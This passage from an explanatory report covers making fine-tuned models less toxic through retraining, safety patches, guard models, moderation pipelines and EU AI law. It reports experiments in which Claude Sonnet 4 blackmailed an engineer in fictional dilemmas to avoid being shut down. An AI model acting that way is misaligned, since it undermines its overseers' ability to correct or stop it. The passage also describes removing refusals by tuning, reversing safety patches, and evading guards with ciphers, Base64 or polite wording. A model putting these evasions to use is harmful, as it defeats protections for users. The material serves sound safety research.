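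More training doesn't necessarily remove behaviour a model learned from bad data. Gulati and Raval trained their model a second time, on benign answers. This reduced misalignment more than steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, but neither method removed the behaviour completely. A company that has kept its LoRA update in a separate file would do better to discard the update, clean the data and train again from the original model.

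Some safety examples improve a model's behaviour on a particular test but not in other situations. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's experiments on its own Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials involving fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well lowered this only to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

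In another dataset, Claude advised users who faced dilemmas of their own. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations gave test results as good as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19 per cent.

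A company could apply this to harassment by including conversations in which an angry manager asks for help with a message to an employee. The assistant would help the manager raise the problem and would explain why a threat or a remark about the employee's illness would be wrong. It is uncertain whether this would work in a small open-weight model. Kutasov and colleagues did not test toxicity or models from other developers, and they warn that those models may respond differently.

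### Detachable patches

A company that lacks the data or budget to retrain a derivative can keep safety training in a separate LoRA file and load it alongside the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA overlapped little with the model's main internal directions, with similarity scores typically below 0.1. Training all the weights gave scores generally above 0.4. The small overlap may explain why a separate safety file can leave general ability mostly intact.

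Han and Takahashi made a patch that needs no further training, and tested it on the derivatives from their audit. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the original instruction-tuned model and recorded its internal state just before each reply. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a safety direction v. The patch then changes a weight matrix W by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

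For any input, this strengthens the part of the matrix's output that already lies along v. If λ is 0.2, that part grows by 20 per cent and the rest stays the same. For small models, finding the directions took one to two minutes on one older data-centre GPU. The same patch then works on any model derived from that original, and the company can remove it at any time.

The table shows the average change on three 100-point scales, where higher is better. The main version uses a separate direction for each layer. The stronger version applies one direction throughout the model, with λ set to 1.

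| Derivatives tested | Safety | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Four of Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Four of Qwen3-1.7B, stronger version | +12.2 | −21.8 | −12.8 |
| Four of Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Four of Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

After the patch, the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives were, on average, safer than the original model. Their general ability was unchanged, but this is weak evidence that the patch does no harm, because they averaged only 7.3 out of 100 before it. The stronger version of the patch made the Qwen derivatives nearly useless for sensitive but harmless work, reducing the share of harmless test requests they answered from 26.3 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

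Despite the average safety gain, three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives got worse on a combined measure of safety, resistance to hacking requests, over-refusal and general ability. For one of them, replacing the harmless prompts used to find the direction with ordinary Alpaca instructions produced a small overall gain instead. RESTA, an earlier patch, improved safety less on the same eight models (by 5.9 points) but slightly reduced over-refusal.

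The safety gains are uncertain because a measured gain could become a loss if only one of the three judge models did the scoring. The prompts used to find the direction came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the patch may work less well on other kinds of requests. Someone could also reverse a published patch to weaken refusals, which is why Han and Takahashi favour releasing such files in stages.

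### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What researchers tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring examples by weight change | Safe and harmful datasets; a gradient for each example | Harmful replies, 7B to 32B models | Gradient-based selection helped little in another experiment |
| Mixing in refusals | A few hundred checked examples | Harmful replies, mainly 7B and 8B models | Poor examples made models less safe |
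| Protecting the first words | The original model's probabilities | Harmful replies, 7B models | Little benefit with conversation summaries |
| Restricting LoRA directions | Harmful prompts, or both the base and instruction-tuned models | Preserving safety behaviour during tuning | The directions only approximate safety |
| DPO with a probe | Labelled replies and access to internal states | Toxicity, one 1B model | A text classifier did at least as well |
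| Further safety tuning | Refusals, harmless look-alikes and general data | Harmful replies and over-refusal, 1B to 8B models | Over-refusal; some learned bias remains |
| Safety-direction patch | The original instruction-tuned model | Harmful replies, over-refusal and ability, 1B to 27B models | More over-refusal; some derivatives got worse |

Of the methods in the table, only the probe has results for toxicity itself, and those come from one very small model. A company that uses any of the others to reduce abusive language has to measure toxicity separately.

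A company tuning its own model can sensibly start by removing abusive examples, mixing in a few hundred refusals along with harmless prompts that resemble the refused ones, and keeping the LoRA update in a separate file. These steps take little effort, and the company can undo them if the tests go badly. A patch is more useful for a model that someone else fine-tuned, provided the company tests that model with and without the patch.

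## What can moderation around the model catch, and what does it miss?

Filters around a tuned model can stop most openly abusive messages. They do much worse when the harm depends on who is speaking, what was said earlier, or a code word. Because abuse is rare in most products, even a good filter will usually flag more harmless messages than abusive ones.

### One message from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks the company's writing assistant for a "funny" email about a colleague's accent. An input check scores the request before it reaches the model. If the score is below the company's limit, the model writes a draft, which an output check then scores. The output check should also receive the request, because the same joke could be a line for a comedy script or an insult to a real person.

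If the output check flags the draft, the software can block it, have the model rewrite it, warn the employee, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Blocking suits clear threats and a warning suits doubtful cases, though a determined bully will click past a warning. The software should log the exchange, the score, the action and the version of the filter so that a reviewer can work out what happened.

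If the filter misses the draft and the employee sends it, the colleague is most likely to notice. She wasn't using the assistant, so she can report the email only if the company accepts reports from people outside the conversation. A reviewer then finds the log entry and decides whether to suspend the employee's access. The employee should be able to appeal to someone other than the reviewer. The law requires some of these steps in some places.

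### How guard models decide

Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard uses a fixed list of categories, such as hate and violence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy behind its training labels. It infers the policy from thousands of examples, so changing the policy requires retraining.

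Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also has fixed categories, but it adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model supports 119 languages and dialects, and one version checks each token as the monitored model generates it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead checks each message against a policy the company supplies, and writes out its reasoning before deciding. A company could tell it to flag drafts that mock a colleague's accent but allow complaints that quote such mockery, and could change the rule the same day. IBM's Granite Guardian combines the two approaches. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes training it to flag biased, hateful, abusive or profane language, and users can add their own criteria.

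Guards often apply written policies incorrectly. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every policy's label was right (*Technical Report*, 2025). The larger version was correct 46.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

Models apply policies less accurately when the rules have exceptions. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies averaging about 20 rules each and asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3 per cent when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 12.9 per cent when the policy also used invented concepts. A company can block a message without the full list, so these scores understate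 how useful a guard can be. But harassment policies need exceptions for things like quotations and fiction, and the lower score on policies with exceptions suggests that guards will often get those wrong.

How a company presents its policy also matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models with a written definition of antisemitism, and all eight did better when the prompt guided them through applying it.

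A company with enough labelled examples can tune a guard to its own categories, but the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar messages. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on conversations from several public datasets in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. Its score for detecting unsafe conversations, on a scale explained below, rose from 80.2 to 91.3 on similar data. On data from two sources left out of training, the tuned guard scored 36.9. Part of that gap may come from a different share of unsafe messages in the left-out data, because overall accuracy fell much less, from 89.0 to 81.5 per cent.

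### How the open guards compare

Most published tests report an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are really unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on English and Chinese replies from two small models and from copies of both with their refusal behaviour removed. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 existing guards on several multilingual tests, including RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

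| Guard | Policy | English replies (Wu and colleagues) | Chinese replies (Wu and colleagues) | RTP-LX prompts (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Fixed categories | 64.7 | 69.5 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Fixed categories | 64.0 | 59.9 | 57 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Fixed categories | 79.4 | 87.4 | 80 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Fixed categories | 82.1 | 88.0 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Written policy | 79.8 | 85.8 | 80 |

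The smallest Qwen3Guard did better than Llama Guard 4 on all three tests, although it has a twentieth of the parameters. Wu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard were more likely to miss unsafe text than to flag safe text, while Google's ShieldGemma was more likely to flag safe text. The most accurate guard on replies, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 14.8 per cent of the safe ones. Three language models decided most of the answers counted as correct by majority vote, which may favour guards that classify text in similar ways to those models.

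The RTP-LX scores need careful interpretation. In *SingGuard* (2026), 95 per cent of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged were toxic, but it caught only 29 per cent of the toxic prompts. The published figures imply that about three-quarters of all the prompts were toxic, so a guard that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of about 86, higher than any guard in the table. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Nvidia's Nemotron guard and the multilingual PolyGuard beat that figure, with 97 and 96. Llama Guard 3 scored 64 in those tests but 46.6 in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), though both papers ranked it well below Qwen3Guard.

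A guard's good average score can hide poor performance in some languages. In *OpenGuardrails*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored about 91 on English prompts and 75 on Indonesian ones. The language of the policy can also affect a guard's scores. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a small test on Mozilla.ai's blog, gave three guards the same policy in English and in Farsi. Glider's scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36 to 53 per cent of cases. FlowJudge's scores hardly changed, but it gave high scores to almost everything.

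The evidence on Granite Guardian is thinner and comes partly from competitors. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a smaller rival model, reports that Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 55 per cent of 532 BeaverTails examples labelled harmless. Semalith itself flagged 47 per cent. Wrong labels may explain part of both figures, because BeaverTails is the noisy dataset that made tuned models less safe in the mixing experiments. IBM released version 4.1 in April 2026. According to figures on Ollama, a site for downloading models, Granite Guardian became much better at checking whether a reply meets several requirements at once, but its score for detecting harm fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

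In *BELLS-O*, the broadest independent comparison, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who do not work for guard vendors, tested 33 systems. The best specialised guards caught about as much harmful content as the best general models, 93 to 96 per cent, and specialised guards typically ran about five times as fast. However, the test contained only clear-cut cases, and the part covering model replies left out hate speech, so the results are weak evidence of how well these guards would stop a model from writing abuse.

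### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a product handles a million messages, of which 2,000 are abusive. A filter catches 90 per cent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It stops 1,800 abusive messages and misses 200. It also flags 9,980 of the 998,000 harmless messages, so only about 15 per cent of its 11,780 flags are right.

If b is the share of messages that are abusive, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags, then

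precision = br ÷ [br + (1 − b)f]

Here b is only 0.002, so even a small f produces more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.18 per cent.

Most guards can produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a message counts as abusive. The table compares three thresholds on the same million messages, using invented rates to illustrate a typical trade-off.

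| Threshold | Abusive messages caught | Abusive messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 97%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,940 | 60 | 49,900 | 4% |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,800 | 200 | 9,980 | 15% |
| High: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,200 | 800 | 998 | 55% |

A company can use different thresholds for different actions, such as a high one for automatic blocking and a lower one for a warning. It can also run two filters in sequence. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages on some sensitive subjects, then has a slower reasoning model review them. Suppose a second filter reviews everything flagged at the low threshold, and keeps the flag on 93 per cent of the abusive messages but removes it from 95 per cent of the harmless ones. Together, the two filters would stop about 1,800 abusive messages,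 as many as a single filter at the middle threshold, but would wrongly flag only about 2,500 harmless ones.

A company can't work out from a published F1 score how many false flags to expect. The filter with the middle threshold has an F1 score of 94 on a test in which half the messages are abusive, but only 26 on the million messages above. A filter with the error rates that Wu and colleagues measured for YuFeng-XGuard-8B would flag about 147,000 harmless messages, and barely 1 per cent of its flags would be right. Ordinary traffic is probably much easier to classify than their test, which included many disguised requests, so a company has to measure the false-flag rate on its own messages.

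### Abuse that depends on context

No threshold would catch harassment made up of many polite messages, each harmless by itself. Software could count requests that name the same person, but it would also flag a payroll officer chasing a missing form, and it would miss a harasser who left out the name.

Coded insults are also hard to catch. If a team calls an older colleague "the antique", a guard has no information that marks the word as an insult. If the guard reads a written policy, the company can add the word to it as soon as someone reports it, but the team can then choose another. Users can also disguise whole messages. When Wu and colleagues tested requests encoded in ciphers or in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score on the replies fell from 86 to 35.

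Filters also make the opposite error, flagging harmless text, when people quote abuse or respond to it. Someone who reports a racist remark has to repeat it, and someone who answers it may use the same words. In *Exstill* (2026), which compares its makers' own guard with others, gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 18 to 29 per cent of harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones. These errors most affect the people the filter is meant to protect, because they have the most reason to quote abuse.

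Whether a reclaimed word is offensive depends on who uses it. A gay man may use a word about himself that would be an insult from a stranger, but the guard has only the text to go on. Asking users about their sexuality or ethnicity would give the guard more context but intrude too much on their privacy. A safer rule is to check whether the message directs the word at someone else.

Guards can also wrongly flag text because of its dialect. They are built from language models, so they may inherit the bias against African-American Vernacular English that Kondapally and colleagues found, though that experiment didn't test guards. Human labels can add to this bias. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) reviews research showing that judgements of toxicity reflect the labellers' perspectives and social experiences.

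A filter's overall false-flag rate can hide differences between groups of users. If two groups each send half of the harmless messages, and the filter wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of one group's and 1.5 per cent of the other's, the overall rate is 1 per cent. A company should compare false-flag rates across the dialects and languages its users write in.

### Communities with different norms

Communities disagree about what is acceptable, and a toxicity score doesn't capture their disagreements. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether such a score could predict which comments Reddit communities valued. The score did slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.45 (chance is 0.5). Some communities reward comments that seem toxic, and many polite comments go unrewarded. The toxic comments a community rewards can still be harmful, since a community can enjoy abusing outsiders.

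Moderators can share some rules across communities and keep others local. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) describes earlier research on what moderators removed, which found that some norms applied across most of Reddit, some in groups of communities and some in only one. Crossmod, a moderation tool based on that research, used eight classifiers for site-wide norms and a hundred for individual communities. A company could similarly ban threats in all its tools but allow insults in its fiction-writing tool and not in its customer-service tool.

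The most detailed recent study of community-specific toxicity covers images rather than text. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts to define harmful pictures of blind people and people with dwarfism, such as blind people wearing blindfolds and adults with dwarfism shown as fantasy characters. The experts labelled 2,400 images from three generators. Existing detectors had classified all of them as safe, but the experts found harm in 32 per cent of the images of blind people and 38 per cent of those of people with dwarfism.

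Giving the detectors the new guidelines hardly helped. Their F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.31, below the 0.32 and 0.38 expected from random guessing. GPT-4o reached 0.78 on dwarfism when the researchers turned the guidelines into yes-or-no questions. Its best score on blindness was 0.50, after it had seen a few worked examples. Small models tuned on fewer than 100 examples reached 0.48 for blindness and 0.59 for dwarfism, but adding or removing one harm from the guidelines changed how well they detected the others.

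Text guards might do better, since they don't have to recognise visual details such as a misdrawn cane. But a company can't assume that a guard will follow a community's rules just because they are pasted into its prompt. It could reasonably start by breaking the rules into specific questions and testing each one with people who know the community.

### Human review and appeals

At one minute each, the 11,780 flags in the example would take a reviewer 196 hours, and about 85% would be false alarms. Reviewers may start to dismiss flags out of habit. They also need to see the whole exchange, because a guard's explanation can be misleading. Wu and colleagues scored guards on how well the passages they cited matched the evidence for the correct label, and the best guard scored only 14 out of 100 on replies. In the Mozilla.ai test, Glider's output criticised names and terms that were not in the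 reply.

Reviewers also have to see the abuse that moderation keeps from others. Xu and colleagues had disability experts label the images so that members of the affected communities would not have to look at hundreds of demeaning pictures. They asked community organisations only to check the guidelines. A company can similarly avoid relying on the staff whom the abuse targets to review it. It can also block the clearest cases automatically and let reviewers stop or swap tasks. It still needs the targeted staff to help write the policy.

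Reading random unflagged messages is a slow way to find missed abuse. In the example, the filter passes 988,220 messages, and only about one in 4,900 is abusive. Reviewing user reports and messages that scored just below the threshold is likely to find more.

Appeals reveal messages that the filter wrongly flagged, but only if users know that it acted. If one in 20 people with a wrongly flagged message appealed, the company would have about 500 appeals to decide. Users who write confidently in the company's main language may be more likely to appeal, so a low number of appeals from a group doesn't mean that the filter rarely makes mistakes on that group's messages. When an appeal succeeds, the company should restore the message, correct the label and add the case to its tests.

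### Can a filter replace the model's own refusals?

A filter can partly make up for a model's weak refusals, but it works better alongside a model that refuses reliably. Suppose users make 2,000 abusive requests and the filter catches 90 per cent of whatever reaches it. If the model's refusals have been removed, 200 requests succeed. If the model declines 95 per cent of the requests itself, only 100 reach the filter and ten succeed.

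That calculation assumes the model and the filter make unrelated mistakes. If the filter catches only half of the requests that get past the model, 50 succeed. Some overlap is likely because developers build guards from the same kinds of models. For example, Qwen3Guard is based on Qwen3, and gpt-oss-safeguard on gpt-oss. A guard from a different model family may make fewer of the same mistakes.

Polite wording probably helps some abuse get past moderation models. Zhao and colleagues wrote replies that broke rules drawn from AI regulations in 13 jurisdictions but avoided openly malicious language. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 3 per cent of them. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged only 44 per cent, even with the relevant rule in its prompt. Many of these rules don't concern abuse, and Qwen3Guard wasn't given them, so the figures don't measure how often moderation models miss harassment.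 But they suggest that a threat in polite business English could go undetected.

A filter can block a cruel message, but unlike a well-trained model, it can't help the sender write a fairer one. Models that write out their reasoning need an extra check, because Wu and colleagues found harmful details in some reasoning that ended in a refusal. Guards were worse at judging reasoning than replies, so it is safer to hide the reasoning from users.

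Every check adds delay and computing costs. Waiting for the full reply gives the guard the most context, but the user sees nothing in the meantime. A guard that checks each token can stop a reply partway through, but it is somewhat less accurate. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard of 83.6 on complete English replies and 80.4 for its token-by-token version. Reasoning guards are even slower. OpenAI has spent up to 16 per cent of the total computing power for some recent launches on safety reasoning, and it sometimes runs the check after the user has seen the reply.

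Moderation also reduces the privacy that leads companies to run a model themselves. A hosted moderation service receives every message the company sends it, whereas an open guard model can run on the company's own servers. Even then, the company has to decide how long to keep the logs and who may read them. Deleting them after a day protects employees who asked the assistant about an illness or a grievance, but it also removes the record that could show a month of harassment. One compromise is to delete most conversations quickly, keep only those that someone has reported or a reviewer has confirmed as abusive, and let only the people handling the case read them.

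## What does European Union law require of an organisation that tunes a model?

Under European Union law, the main duty of a business that runs an ordinary tuned chatbot is currently to tell people they are talking to a machine. No EU law requires the chatbot to be polite. The business will have much heavier duties if the model helps to choose between job applicants, and it may owe compensation if the model's output injures someone.

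Three laws matter most. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI models and the products built on them. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers services that store or spread what their users post. The revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product causes injury or damage.

### One business, three roles

The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which combines a model with other components, such as a chat window. A business that tunes a model is a downstream modifier, and it may also be the provider and the deployer of the system that contains the model.

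A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and sells or uses it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers include a company that builds a chatbot for its own use and one that retrains another provider's system and uses the result under its own name. A company that pays an outside partner to do the tuning is still the provider.

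A deployer uses a system under its own authority, meaning that it decides what the system is for and how to use it, even if another firm runs the servers. Employees who follow its instructions are not separate deployers. A company that tunes, brands and runs its own chatbot is therefore usually both provider and deployer.

| Role | When a business has it | Duties that bear on toxic or biased output |
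|---|---|---|
| Provider of a modified model | After very extensive further training | Document the change and summarise the new training data; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce serious risks |
| Provider of a system | When it builds or commissions a system and supplies or uses it under its own name | Tell people they are dealing with AI and mark generated text; for high-risk uses, also manage risks, check data for bias and allow for human oversight |
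| Deployer of a system | When it uses a system in its work | Avoid prohibited uses; for high-risk uses, also assign human oversight, monitor the system and inform the people affected |

Providers and deployers must also help their staff learn to use AI competently. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, removed the requirement to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of competence.

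The Act's transparency duties still apply when an organisation uses an open model. The Act exempts some free and open-source systems from other rules, but not from these. If a developer publishes only the weights, the business that turns them into a chatbot has these duties instead of the developer.

### When tuning makes a business a model provider

The AI Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It doesn't specify how much tuning makes an organisation a provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an organisation that tunes a model normally becomes a provider only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original model.

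A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is less than a millionth of the original compute. The business would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and on even more with LoRA, which needs somewhat less compute per token.

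If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², for most general-purpose models. For the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Even the lower threshold is almost 70,000 times the compute in the example.

The Commission also uses 10²³ as a rough test of whether a language model is general-purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²², so the final version covers fewer small models.

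A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

### The dispute over the compute test

The compute used to tune a model is a poor measure of how much safety the model has lost. Guo and colleagues removed most of an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals with five passes through 100 harmless examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, the training would have taken about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold in the worked example.

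Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe how this could leave nobody obliged to carry out the safety evaluations that the Act normally requires for the most advanced models. In their example, an organisation tunes such a model on hate speech from 4chan but uses too little compute to become a model provider. The original developer did not do the tuning, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because it is hateful.

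Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold but adding a short assessment of likely consequences. A business would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or the assessment showed a major new risk. Tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually raise no concern. Tuning on hate speech, or changing the weights to remove refusals, would usually make the business a provider however little compute it used.

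The European Commission defends the high threshold in its published answers to common questions. It wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. Hacker and Holweg accept that many smaller firms lack the staff or technical skill to test every change thoroughly. A compute threshold is also easy to check, while two firms could honestly disagree about whether a risk is "major".

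For an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, the choice of test for who counts as the provider makes little difference to toxicity, because an organisation that became the provider would have to document the tuning but not test for abuse. The criticism is much stronger for models with systemic risk, whose providers must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

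### What applies in December 2026

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk uses but left most of the transparency rules on schedule. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions, including the ban on harmful manipulation, and the AI literacy duty |
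| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time to mark output from older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
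| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

A provider has to design a chatbot so that people know from the first exchange that they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission, one prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions or calling the bot an "assistant" is not. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious. The Commission doesn't think this exception covers public helpdesk bots, but it may cover an internal tool for trained staff who know what they are using.

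Some products are likely to need repeated reminders. The Commission's examples include complaints handling, health advice, AI companions and systems that interact with children. An employee who properly reviews the model's draft and sends it personally doesn't need to add a notice, but the possibility of human review alone doesn't remove the duty.

Providers must also mark generated text so that software can detect it, unless the system only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's text substantially unchanged. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content* gives a later date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection tools interoperable. A mark might help someone who receives threats show that a machine wrote them, but it may be lost if the sender copies the text into an email.

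The ban on manipulation covers deceptive or manipulative techniques that seriously distort a person's choices and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic hardship. A rude reply about a late parcel would not meet these conditions, but a companion chatbot tuned to frighten lonely users into paying might, if the harm were serious enough. The company need not have intended the harm, so a system that chooses replies only to keep users engaged carries some legal risk.

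The prohibitions that began on 2 December 2026 cover images, video, audio and similar material, so they have little direct effect on a text-only model. Under the amendments, a provider breaks the ban if the prohibited material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union lists refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse among the possible safeguards. EU law has no similar rule for abusive text.

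### Hiring and tests for bias

From December 2027, the AI Act will treat many employment uses as high-risk, including tools that filter applications, rank candidates or evaluate staff. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the delay to this date, which also applies to education and credit assessment. Some tools that do only narrow preparatory work are not high-risk, unless they profile people. The boundary between the two categories is still uncertain, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on it in 2026.

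A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what a system is for. In Hacker and Holweg's view, this happens when a company's personnel department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates, even if someone checks the results by hand. On that view, a business that moves its tuned support model into recruitment would also become a provider.

Such a provider has to examine its training data for bias and correct what it finds. It also has to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical help it needs. The European Union exempts suppliers of many free and open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. An employer may struggle to get such an agreement from a developer that simply put its weights online.

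If an employer is already using a system on 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Retraining the model on new hiring decisions might count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Testing for bias often requires personal data that the law specially protects, such as ethnicity, religion or health. Since July 2026, the AI Act has let the providers and deployers of any AI system use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The use must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymous data must be inadequate. The provider or deployer must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Age and sex are not specially protected, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

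This provision permits bias testing but does not require it. The ban on passing the data to other parties could cause problems for the many companies that rely on outside partners for tuning.

### When the Digital Services Act applies

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to a tuned model mainly when the service around it stores or publishes what users provide. A hosting service stores information at a user's request. An online platform also spreads that information to the public, as a social network does.

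A simple stand-alone chatbot's replies probably fall outside the hosting rules, because the company's own software writes them. If users can publish their conversations or build characters for other people to use, the service hosts user content and may be a platform. A chatbot that searches the web might instead count as a search engine. In the 2026 amendments, the EU's legislators refer to AI systems that qualify as very large platforms or search engines, so they expect the DSA to cover some AI products.

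When a platform builds a bot into its service, the rest of the platform remains subject to the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Act protects hosting services from liability for illegal content that users supply, as long as the services don't know about it or act quickly once they do. A platform probably can't rely on that protection for posts that its own bot writes. But it would have to treat posts from an outsider's automated account like any other user's, for example if someone repeated Yannic Kilcher's GPT-4chan stunt on a European platform.

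The same applies when a person copies abuse from a chatbot and posts it on a platform. The platform's duties depend on whether the post is illegal, not on whether a model wrote it. The company that runs the chatbot has no DSA duty to remove the post, because it is on someone else's service.

Every hosting service, however small, needs an electronic way for people to report illegal content. Each report should explain why the content is illegal and where to find it. The service has to confirm receipt, decide carefully and without undue delay, and tell the person who made the report what it decided. If it removes a post or suspends an account, it normally has to tell the affected user why. A service that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must inform the authorities.

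Online platforms also have to run a free complaints system, open for at least six months after each decision. They may not rely on software alone to decide complaints, and a user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. Businesses with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros are generally exempt from these platform rules, but they still have to accept reports if they host content.

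These procedures leave out much of the abuse that a toxicity classifier would flag. Threats and some hate speech are illegal across the EU, but national laws differ on insults, and many cruel messages are lawful. A platform can still ban lawful abuse in its terms of service.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have wider duties once the Commission designates them as very large. They must assess their risks at least once a year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The assessment covers discrimination, gender-based violence and harm to children or to mental well-being, so it can include legal content. They must also assess the risks before adding a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, which could include a tuned chatbot. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission starts from this work when it checks whether an AI system inside such a service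 complies with the AI Act.

### Who pays when a tuned model causes injury

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that businesses put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. The person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, although courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume some facts in technically difficult cases.

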